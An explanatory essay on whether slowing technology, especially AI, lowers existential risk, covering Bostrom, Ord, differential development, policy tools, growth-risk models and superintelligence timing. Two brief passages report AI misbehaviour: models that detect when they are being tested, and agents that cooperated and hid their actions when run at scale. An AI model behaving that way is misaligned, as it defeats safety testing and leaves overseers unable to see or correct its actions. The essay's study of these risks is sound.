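Slowing a technology makes people wait for its benefits. In "Astronomical Waste", his 2003 paper on settling space, Nick Bostrom calculated how much such a delay could lose. He ends by arguing for safety, although his calculation seems at first to support the fastest possible progress.

### Ten trillion lives a second

The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that each star could support ten billion people, so the supercluster could support 10²³ people at once. If they lived for about a century each, every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. With digital minds, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second. If these lives would be worth living, it seems that a utilitarian should work only on speeding up technology.

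But a delay loses only the lives at the start of this future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of them. Suppose humanity has a chance *p* of surviving to settle space, and the settled future would last *T* years. A delay of *d* years raises the chance of survival by *c*. The delay is worthwhile if

(p + c)(T − d) > pT

If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% would offset a delay of ten million years. If the chance of survival starts at 83%, one extra percentage point would offset a delay of about 12 million years. A ten-year delay would need to lower the risk by only about a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

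### What the calculation needs

The break-even point depends on how long the future would be. If humanity would last a million years, a ten-year delay must lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points to break even. If the risk stays at one in six every century, the expected future is only about 500 years, and the same delay must lower the risk by about two percentage points. These figures somewhat overstate the loss from waiting because they assign no value to the years of delay, even though people would still be living ordinary lives.

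Discounting the future at 1% a year changes the answer much more. Each year of delay then makes everything that follows worth about 1% less today, so cutting risk by one percentage point would justify waiting about one year instead of ten million.

The calculation also depends on the total view, or something close to it. On a person-affecting view, the ten trillion lives a second are no loss, because those people would never exist. Bostrom says extinction would then be bad mainly because it would take about 40 years from each person alive, which makes it comparable to poverty or disease. He adds that rapid progress might allow some people now alive to live for an extremely long time, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age before life-extending technology arrives against the risk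 of dying in a catastrophe.

Bostrom slightly overstates the case when he says that someone who holds the total view should always choose safety over speed, since his own calculation limits how long a delay is worthwhile. More importantly, the delay must reduce the risk. If researchers learn nothing in ten years and then build the same dangerous machine, they have only postponed the disaster. Some economic models even imply that faster growth lowers the total risk. The delay must also end, or humanity loses the future that the delay was meant to protect.

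A delay might affect more than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests moving irreversible decisions to times when conditions are better, which could mean making some of them sooner.

### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

The break-even calculation assumes that a delay doesn't change when humanity's future ends. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what happens if the end date depends on progress. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, from medicine to moral norms, permanently a year ahead of schedule.

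In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of the future as the area under a curve showing how well things are going at each moment. Whether speeding up progress increases this value can depend on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. Suppose humanity has ten years left, and the quality of life is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. If progress jumps ahead by a year, the first year has a quality of 2. If humanity still ends after ten years, because of an asteroid for example, the last year has a quality of 11 and the total rises to 65. But if the end comes from an invention that people make once they reach level 10, it now comes after nine years. The total then falls to 54, because humanity skips the year at level 1 without gaining one at level 11.

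Historians can show that progress has made lives longer and richer, but we can't tell from that evidence which of these two cases we are in. Ord lists the death of the Sun and supervolcanoes among the ends that would come on a fixed date, and nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy among those that progress might bring forward. He doesn't try to judge which kind is more likely. Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but he points out that there is little natural risk to remove, while technology seems to be adding larger risks.

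Ord calls himself an advocate for progress and does not conclude that it is bad. Even if progress brings humanity's end forward, it may still be better than no progress. His argument also gives only weak support for slowing everything down. In the example, delaying all progress by a year would add one more year at a quality of 1, and the fatal invention would still arrive. A longtermist has much more to gain by preventing that invention from killing everyone.

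### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of all technology. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another: making the dangerous technology itself safer, defending people against it, or replacing it with something less risky.

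In biology, for example, benchtop DNA synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company that might screen the order. Suppose these machines will be common in five years, but reliable screening inside them is eight years away. An attacker would have three years to make dangerous sequences unnoticed. If funders brought the screening forward by two years and regulators held the machines back by one, both would arrive in six years, and biologists would wait only one extra year for the machines.

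For AI, the aim is to learn how to make powerful systems safe before anyone builds them. Suppose powerful AI is 10 years away and a reliable method of alignment is 12 years away. Slowing all AI research so that both take 50% longer would make things worse, because AI would arrive after 15 years and alignment after 18, widening the gap from two years to three. Moving researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer could close the gap while delaying AI much less.

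The order of inventions has mattered before. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that vaccines could have been invented before long sea voyages, and could then have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. People can also prepare for some dangers in advance. Quantum computers will eventually be able to break most current encryption, so Google and the US National Security Agency are already working on replacements.

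Speeding up a protective technology is usually easier than slowing a dangerous one, because one willing funder may be enough to speed up a technology, while slowing one can require everyone to hold back. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 64%.

All this depends on knowing which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks danger is easiest to predict when it comes from a technology's defining feature, as with research that makes a virus more contagious, and hardest to predict for technologies with many uses. That is a serious problem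 for AI, because the same advance might help both an attacker and a safety researcher.

### What if one invention could destroy civilisation?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has far stronger policing and global governance.

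To show what such an invention might look like, he imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Other scientists would have found the method anyway. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be lost.

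States could survive such an invention only if they could stop almost every attempt to use it. Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour and alerts officials, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of its economic output. Such a system would take years to build, but instructions for a weapon could spread online within days. Governments might therefore have to build the system before they knew of any invention that required it.

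He does not say they should. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he leaves open whether it is true. He also accepts that such a system could help a despot crush every rebellion.

Longtermists have a further reason to be cautious about total surveillance. Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines the devastation of civilisation to include the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half of world output for more than ten years. Humanity would probably recover from either, but might never escape a tyranny with total surveillance. As with a world government that prevents extinction but restricts freedom for ever, the extra safety might not be worth the permanent loss. More limited measures are much easier to justify. For example, governments could let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA, which would protect against one kind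 of devastating technology without monitoring everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, and he warns that extreme cases tend to make bad policy. This is a good objection to building a surveillance state now, but a weaker one to looking for dangerous inventions in advance, since a black ball might appear without any earlier trend. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to show where the most dangerous ones lie. The mapmakers would face Szilard's problem, because a detailed map could also guide an attacker.

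### Pauses, bans, licences, liability and thresholds

Longtermism favours a policy that slows a technology only if the policy improves the expected value of the far future after counting the delays it causes, its side effects and the chance that people evade it.

| Policy | How it works | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops certain work for a limited time | People use the time to reduce the danger, and then restart |
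| Ban | Forbids a technology or one use of it | Few enough people evade it, and humanity can do without what it forbids |
| Licensing | Allows only approved people or companies to do the work | Careless and malicious people can't get approval or work without it |
| Liability | Makes people pay for the harm they cause | The prospect of paying prevents irreversible harm before it happens |
| Safety threshold | Stops work at a stated level of danger until developers meet a stated standard | Tests detect the danger in time, and somebody can enforce the stop |

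Bostrom gives an example of a pause that would clearly be justified. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Suppose instead that they had found a 1% chance that it would, and needed another ten years of study to be sure. If the future would last a billion years, removing a 1% risk would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Yet the project's leaders might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. A pause that seems excellent for humanity as a whole can fail because no country wants to wait while others continue.

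Bans have a mixed record. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and there seems to be little interest in them today. But people still make recreational drugs after decades of laws against them. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce the rules, and worst when people can develop the technology cheaply in private. AI partly fits both descriptions. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find, but demand for AI is enormous and people can copy a finished model. The American government's attempt to restrict the spread of encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is easy to copy.

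All the bans he examined were imperfect. An imperfect ban would not be enough for a weapon that one person could use to kill everyone, but it can still delay a technology that depends on research, because most scientists work openly, obey the law and need funding. The delay has value if others use it to prepare a defence.

Licensing suits work that needs specialised equipment or training. Governments could, for example, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. This might help most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, before it becomes easy to use. But licensing doesn't prevent approved companies from making honest mistakes, so regulators would also have to inspect the work.

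Liability works well for harm that builds up slowly. A government can fine polluters afterwards, and the climate can tolerate a few who escape. But nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of killing everyone. Its expected loss is at most $10 billion, which it may accept for a chance of much larger profits. The threat of lawsuits could still help if courts punished companies heavily for small accidents with the same causes as large ones, but it wouldn't deter someone who wanted to destroy civilisation.

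Safety thresholds have an advantage over a pause of fixed length because developers can restart as soon as they solve the safety problem. Their weakness is that danger is hard to measure. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release between four and eight megatons. It released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. A threshold for AI would need a wide margin for such mistakes, especially as some models can detect when they are being tested.

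### Why not stop for good?

Bostrom opposes stopping all invention, even though any new invention might be a black ball, and most longtermists agree with him. A complete stop would require ending almost all inventive activity everywhere, which is hardly realistic. He thinks a successful stop would itself be an existential catastrophe because people, though they survived, would never cure the remaining diseases, settle other planets or discover better ways to live.

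Permanently halting progress could greatly reduce the expected number of future lives, even if it prevented extinction. Newberry estimates that there could be 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth, or 10²⁷ if biological people fill the Solar System. If a permanent halt guaranteed the first future, while continued progress carried a 10% risk of extinction and just a 1% chance of the second future, progress would still have an expected value of about 10²⁵ lives, a hundred billion times as many as the halt.

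The argument is much weaker without space settlement. If humanity will stay on Earth for a million years either way, the halt gives 10¹⁴ lives for certain and progress gives them with a 90% chance. Progress is then the better choice only if it would make the average life more than 11% better. That is easy to believe, given how much life has improved in the past two centuries, but progress no longer has an overwhelming advantage. The halt would also leave people exposed to existing dangers, including nuclear weapons.

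Giving up one dangerous technology is different, because humanity can usually reach a good future without it. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because making nuclear power slightly cheaper isn't worth making nuclear weapons easier to build. Advanced AI is a harder case because a permanent ban might mean giving up an enormous range of benefits, including help against other existential risks. Longtermists who want to slow AI therefore usually have a reason to want safe AI later.

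A temporary halt could also become permanent by accident. To enforce one worldwide, governments might need powers they later refuse to give up, or voters might come to fear the technology so much that no government dares to restart. If a permanent halt would be about as bad as extinction, a pause that lowers existential risk by two percentage points is not worth a 3% chance of never ending. A treaty that expires unless renewed would make that outcome less likely, as would agreeing at the start on what developers must show before they resume.

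## Can slowing technology increase the danger?

Slowing technology keeps the world in its present condition for longer, and with it the present dangers. If researchers took ten extra years to make AI safe, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have ten more years in which it could happen first. Whether slowing down helps depends on which dangers build up over time and which come with new inventions.

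### State risk and transition risk

State risks, such as the danger from nuclear arsenals, build up over time. Suppose such a risk has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. Over 100 years, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If a new technology ended the danger after 50 years, the chance would be 4.9%, so it is safer to get through the dangerous period quickly.

A transition risk does not build up in this way. Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of destroying humanity soon after it arrives. If it simply arrives sooner, the risk is still 5%. But if its developers skip tests to finish early, the risk might rise to 8%.

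The two kinds of risk can interact. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats superintelligent AI as a transition risk that might also end the state risks, because a system that did not destroy humanity could prevent later catastrophes. Suppose the technology with the 5% risk would end the 0.1% yearly danger. If it arrives after 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 14%. Bringing it forward to year 50 lowers the total by more than four percentage points. Hurrying is therefore safer unless it raises the technology's own risk above about 9.6%.

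### Why might growth make the world safer?

The most detailed economic argument against slowing down is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

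Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper alone and shared it in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In that version, published as a working paper in 2020, the danger came from producing consumer goods. Faster growth raised the risk at first but improved humanity's chances in the long run. By 2024, Trammell had joined him as co-author. The danger now came from technology itself, and the paper had a new section on transition risk. The December 2025 version weighs state risk against transition risk to find the safest growth rate.

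Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year. The cumulative risk, *X*, is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years, and the chance of surviving all those years is e^(−X). A hazard rate of 0.1% for 100 years, as in the example above, gives an *X* of 0.1 and a 90.5% chance of survival. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, *X* grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

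Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain and a burst of faster progress changes nothing. If it does become safe enough, a burst lowers *X* because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Stopping permanently is the worst choice, since the hazard rate then stays at its current level for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924, when the yearly danger was perhaps much lower. Humanity would face the nuclear stand-offs again, and repeating the past century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

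To explain why technology might become safe, they point to wealth. An extra $1,000 a year matters enormously to someone who lives on $2,000 and very little to someone who lives on $200,000, while the richer person has a more comfortable life to lose. A richer society should therefore be willing to give up a larger share of its income for safety. In the model, a planner chooses the share of potential income that people consume, *x*. They give up the rest to reduce risk, for example by forgoing dangerous methods of production or paying for pandemic detection. If *A* is the level of technology,

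hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the danger if people keep consuming the same share of their income, and halving that share at a given level of technology cuts the danger to a quarter. So when technology doubles potential income, people could keep their old standard of living, spend all the extra income on safety, and face half the original danger.

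At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and badly want more income, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner spends more and more on safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

Their simulation starts in 1949, with technology growing at 2% a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1% today, peaks at just under 0.2% around 2049, and eventually declines by only about 0.4% a year. They chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear, so it is not a forecast. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe from today onwards. If all technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

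That benefit is small compared with the harm a careless transition could do. If the same jump also raised a separate, one-off AI risk from 5% to just over 6%, the gain would disappear.

The simulation also depends on γ, a number economists use to measure how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of her next dollar. The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, at which doubling her income cuts that value by about 65%. If γ is 1 or less, the planner never cuts the hazard rate fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Below 1, faster growth can bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put γ above 1.

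### What if invention itself is dangerous?

A reader of Aschenbrenner's post compared the problem to walking or running in the rain. State risks are like falling rain, where running keeps you drier because you spend less time in it. Transition risks are more like drops hanging motionless in the air, because you would hit the same number at any speed.

The 2024 version of the model therefore lets the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger, so the total doubles.

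Safety spending changes this result, because a planner who sees danger rising spends more on safety. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any ζ below 5, provided the planner is already paying for safety. But the formula assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is true of wastewater monitoring but not of protective equipment, which each new laboratory needs for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula exaggerates this advantage, and they don't claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

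The December 2025 version allows that haste can increase the total transition risk, according to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business publication. In that case, there can be a rate beyond which going faster is no longer safer, but the safest rate is still above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

A rate above zero may still be slower than today's. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. At normal speed, the world takes 100 years to leave a dangerous stage, and the inventions needed to leave it carry a one-off risk of 5%. That risk doubles whenever the speed doubles.

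| Speed of progress | Years in the dangerous stage | One-off risk | Total risk if the yearly danger is 0.1% | Total risk if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 400 | 1.25% | 33.8% | 5.1% |
| Half | 200 | 2.5% | 20.2% | 4.4% |
| Normal | 100 | 5% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Double | 50 | 10% | 14.4% | 10.4% |
| Quadruple | 25 | 20% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

The safest speed of progress is between normal and double if the yearly danger is 0.1%, but about half of normal if it is 0.01%. Someone can therefore accept that the safest growth rate is positive and still want slower progress.

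### Does the result depend on good policy?

The planner in the model doesn't have to be a longtermist. In the simulation, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year and so gives little weight to distant generations. But the planner must spend the right amount on safety given that rate. Shulman and Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite on this point, think real governments spend far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

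If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable instead, technology can advance faster than they do. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is the number of years from now. Humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if technology grows in line with (1 + *t*)^0.5, but catastrophe is certain if it grows in line with (1 + *t*)^1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an example of this form to show that faster progress can be fatal when policy doesn't respond to it. They say that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if a policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that growth would bring.

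In the model, growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the model is not an argument against regulation. If a government promised never to restrict dangerous technology, the hazard rate in the main example would keep rising and a catastrophe would be certain.

According to a *Summary* of "High risk, low reward", Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's early model is the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doesn't accept it. He objects that the model makes consumption the source of existential risk, while the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying dangers. A rich society can choose to burn less coal, but consuming less would not erase its knowledge of how to make a deadly virus.

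Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model escapes this objection because its hazard rate rises with technology. That answers only part of the objection, since the model still assumes that β is larger than α, which means that people can always reduce the danger by spending their extra income on safety. If they can't, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe is unavoidable and speed makes no difference. The assumption is plausible for pandemics, because respirators and early detection are cheap compared with a rich country's income. It is much less plausible for an AI system that has already taken control, because people might no longer be able to spend money on stopping it.

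*Existential Risk and Growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 version with input from Trammell, advised readers not to change their views much in response to the paper. That advice still seems right for the exact numbers. The claim that a permanent standstill would be dangerous is more robust, because it requires only that some danger remains each year.

### Does it apply to AI alone?

The result about faster progress applies when all technology advances together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it does not cover speeding up some technologies and not others, and they accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research on making pathogens could work better than any change in the overall pace. A longtermist can therefore believe their result and still favour differential technological development.

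The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI acceleration* nevertheless applies the result to AI, arguing that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the danger. That is true if each step is equally safe at either speed. But if researchers need two years after each step to find and correct its faults, finishing in five years means taking most steps before they have corrected the faults in the previous one.

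One reader of Aschenbrenner's post gave two other reasons to treat AI differently. The first was an argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that work on an unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on a safe one, and that extra computing power helps the unsafe project more. Faster growth would then increase the unsafe project's advantage. The second was that in one of the early paper's graphs, faster growth seems to raise the chance of extinction over the next 100 years, with the benefits coming only later. If AI determines humanity's future within that time, those benefits may never arrive.

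Another objection, from a comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that the argument probably fails if the risk curve has a very high peak, as it might with AGI. In the model, though, a higher peak is a stronger reason to get past it quickly. The comment's stronger point is that people might be able to lower the peak by spending a larger share of their resources on safety. If that work takes time, reaching the peak later could be safer.

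Trammell suggested in a comment that if the current danger is 1% a century, stopping growth might lower it only to about 0.8%, because most of it is state risk from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, and would continue while AI was delayed. He added that most of Ord's much higher figure for this century comes from developments Ord expects later in the century. That is a good argument against stopping everything, but it also means that much of the danger may still be avoidable.

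Ord's estimates give a rough break-even point for delaying AI alone. His figures for engineered pathogens and nuclear war come to about 0.34% a decade if spread evenly over the century. Suppose safe AI would end both dangers on the day it arrived. A ten-year delay would then break even if it lowered Ord's 10% risk from AI by 0.34 percentage points, or about 3% of that risk. The superforecasters' much lower estimates give almost the same proportion. Including every other hazard in Ord's total would raise the 3% to about 7%.

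These figures make state risk a weak objection to delaying AI if people use the time well. Natural hazards add almost nothing to state risk, since Ord estimates all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 a century. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the alternative to making AGI go well is to "wait for the asteroid to hit", but Ord's estimate implies that this wait could be long.

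### How could a pause backfire?

If some developers stop, less careful ones might overtake them. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, models two teams racing to build AGI. Each unit of AI use makes people richer but adds about 1% to the risk of extinction. In one example, a leader far enough ahead can stop at 40 units, the best level for everyone, and humanity has a 67% chance of survival. If the lead is half as large, the leader has to use about 139 units to discourage its rival, and the chance falls to about 25%. (The draft prints these chances as 0.67% and 0.25%, apparently by mistake.) The values are illustrative, and the model assumes both teams know exactly how far ahead the leader is, which real rivals rarely do. But the example shows why a pause that uses up the leader's advantage could make the rest of the race more dangerous.

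*Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes a shorter pause to avoid this problem. The leading country could stop for a month by itself and still keep its lead. By the end of the month, it might be clear that a longer pause was worthwhile, and better AI systems than today's could advise on how long it should last. If the leader were six months ahead, it would lose a sixth of its advantage in that month. It could not extend the pause many times without an agreement, so it would have to spend much of the month persuading its rivals to stop too.

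A pause might also end with a sudden jump. Suppose better chips and methods let developers train a model with twice as much effective computing power each year, and governments forbid larger models for two years but let chip production and research continue. When the ban ends, companies could go straight to models with four times the computing power, without having tested the size in between. No government has imposed and then lifted a general pause on training AI models, so nobody knows how large the jump would be. Governments could make it smaller by raising the limit gradually, for example by doubling it every six months if the previous models passed their tests. They could also limit the supply of chips during the pause, though this would be harder to agree on.

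Enforcing a pause could concentrate power. "Muddling along is more likely than dystopia" quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The essay responds that regulating nuclear power probably slowed American economic growth over the following 45 years, but other industries kept innovating and the results were hardly catastrophic. The United States also didn't need a world government to regulate its own reactors. This is decent evidence that a country can hold back one technology without becoming a tyranny, but weaker evidence about a worldwide ban on AI, which countries would have to enforce against one another for as long as it lasted. Belrose's worry therefore applies much more to a permanent ban than to a short pause on training in large data centres, which inspectors can find.

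Nuclear power also shows how restricting one technology can increase the use of a worse one. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that opponents of nuclear power did not reduce the demand for electricity, so power companies burned more coal. Similarly, if governments stopped companies from building new AI models but not from selling the old ones, businesses might put models with known faults in charge of more and more work. Governments could reduce this danger by setting safety standards for the use of existing models during the pause.

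People also learn about a technology by using it. How OpenAI's agents could cooperate and hide their actions became clear only when the company ran them in large numbers in July 2026. Researchers studying each agent alone might have missed this. If a pause prevented such tests, developers could restart knowing little more than when they stopped.

But a pause on building more capable models need not stop researchers from studying existing ones. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three things that developers need, alongside progress on safety and better evaluation of risks. Researchers could spend a pause on the other two, for instance by running the July agents again under secure conditions to find out how training had shaped their behaviour. They would still learn less about future models than about existing ones, because some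 faults may appear only in more capable systems. They are therefore likely to learn more from the first year of studying today's models than from the tenth.

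## Should AI be slowed if only people alive today count?

For a longtermist, even a slight fall in the risk of extinction easily justifies delaying AI by ten years. People alive today would lose far more from the delay, because hundreds of millions of them will die in those ten years, and a safe superintelligence might have saved them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how long they should be willing to wait. His earlier papers helped persuade longtermists to put existential risk first. Here he deliberately considers only what would be best for people who already exist, so his results can't show what a longtermist should do.

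### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Some opponents of building superintelligence compare it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will die even if superintelligence is never built, most of them within a few decades.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everybody's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. That would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

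(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom has told critics that this does not make a 97% risk acceptable. That figure is only the point at which a launch stops raising average lifespan, and the model leaves out who gains and how much people value their extra years. He also writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

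### How long is it worth waiting?

People could also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, while safety work lowers the risk of a failed launch by a fixed proportion. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before a launch (0.025), m₁ is the chance after a successful one (0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the limit is about 19%. People who face a 20% risk should wait eight months for it to drop to 19%, and people who face a 50% risk should wait more than nine years.

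The next table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, ten years of waiting lowers it only to about 45%, and in the model 22% of people die in the meantime. If it falls by 90% a year, it reaches 0.5% after two years, and waiting longer gains little. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, when waiting helps but takes a long time.

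Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years that are further away, so he discounts them at 3% a year. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. And a person who already expects to live for centuries may value another decade less than someone with ten years left. For this, he uses an estimate from health economics that doubling someone's remaining years makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable. Researchers based that estimate on choices about ordinary lifespans, so applying it to 1,400 years is a guess.

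This table adds the complications one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Extra years also worth less to the long-lived | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

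Bostrom concludes that long delays make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. The last column is a reason for less confidence, since a modest discount rate changes the best delay from zero to 29 years. In the simplest model, discounting at 3% a year also lowers the limit from 97% to 44%, because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years.

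If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date under the assumptions in the last row still carries about a one in five chance that everyone will die.

### Counting the deaths

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the eight billion people alive. Extinction would kill all eight billion. If we count only deaths and assume that a successful AI launch would prevent all the deaths that now occur, a one-year delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. This simple calculation is separate from Bostrom's models.

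A ten-year delay must therefore cut the risk from AI by about eight percentage points to be justified for the sake of people alive today. On the total view, with a future of a billion years, it would have to cut the risk by only about a millionth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate could support a ten-year delay for living people's sake only if it removed most of the risk. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% could support a delay of at most about six months, even if it removed the risk entirely.

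Bostrom's models overstate this death rate. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the true figure is about 0.8%, because most people are still decades away from old age. The models therefore make a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. Putting 0.8% into his formula lowers the limit from 19% to about 6%. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is then about eleven years instead of eight months. So even a reader who accepts the rest of the simple timing model has reason to favor a much longer delay than the first table suggests.

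### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects that rate to jump once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He supposes that the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

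With the lower of the two middle rates, a 50% risk would fall to about 35% in the first few months and 26% a year later. It would take another five years to reach 20%. If AGI were available today, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which ends just as progress slows. A 5% risk would justify a pause of less than four months, and an 80% risk would justify a pause of more than six years.

If research before AGI is so much less productive, it can also make sense to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 50%, and safety work lowers it by only 5% a year until then. In the model, the best course would be to build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is best to move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before using it widely. If the risk is 80%, hurrying is no longer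 best in the same model.

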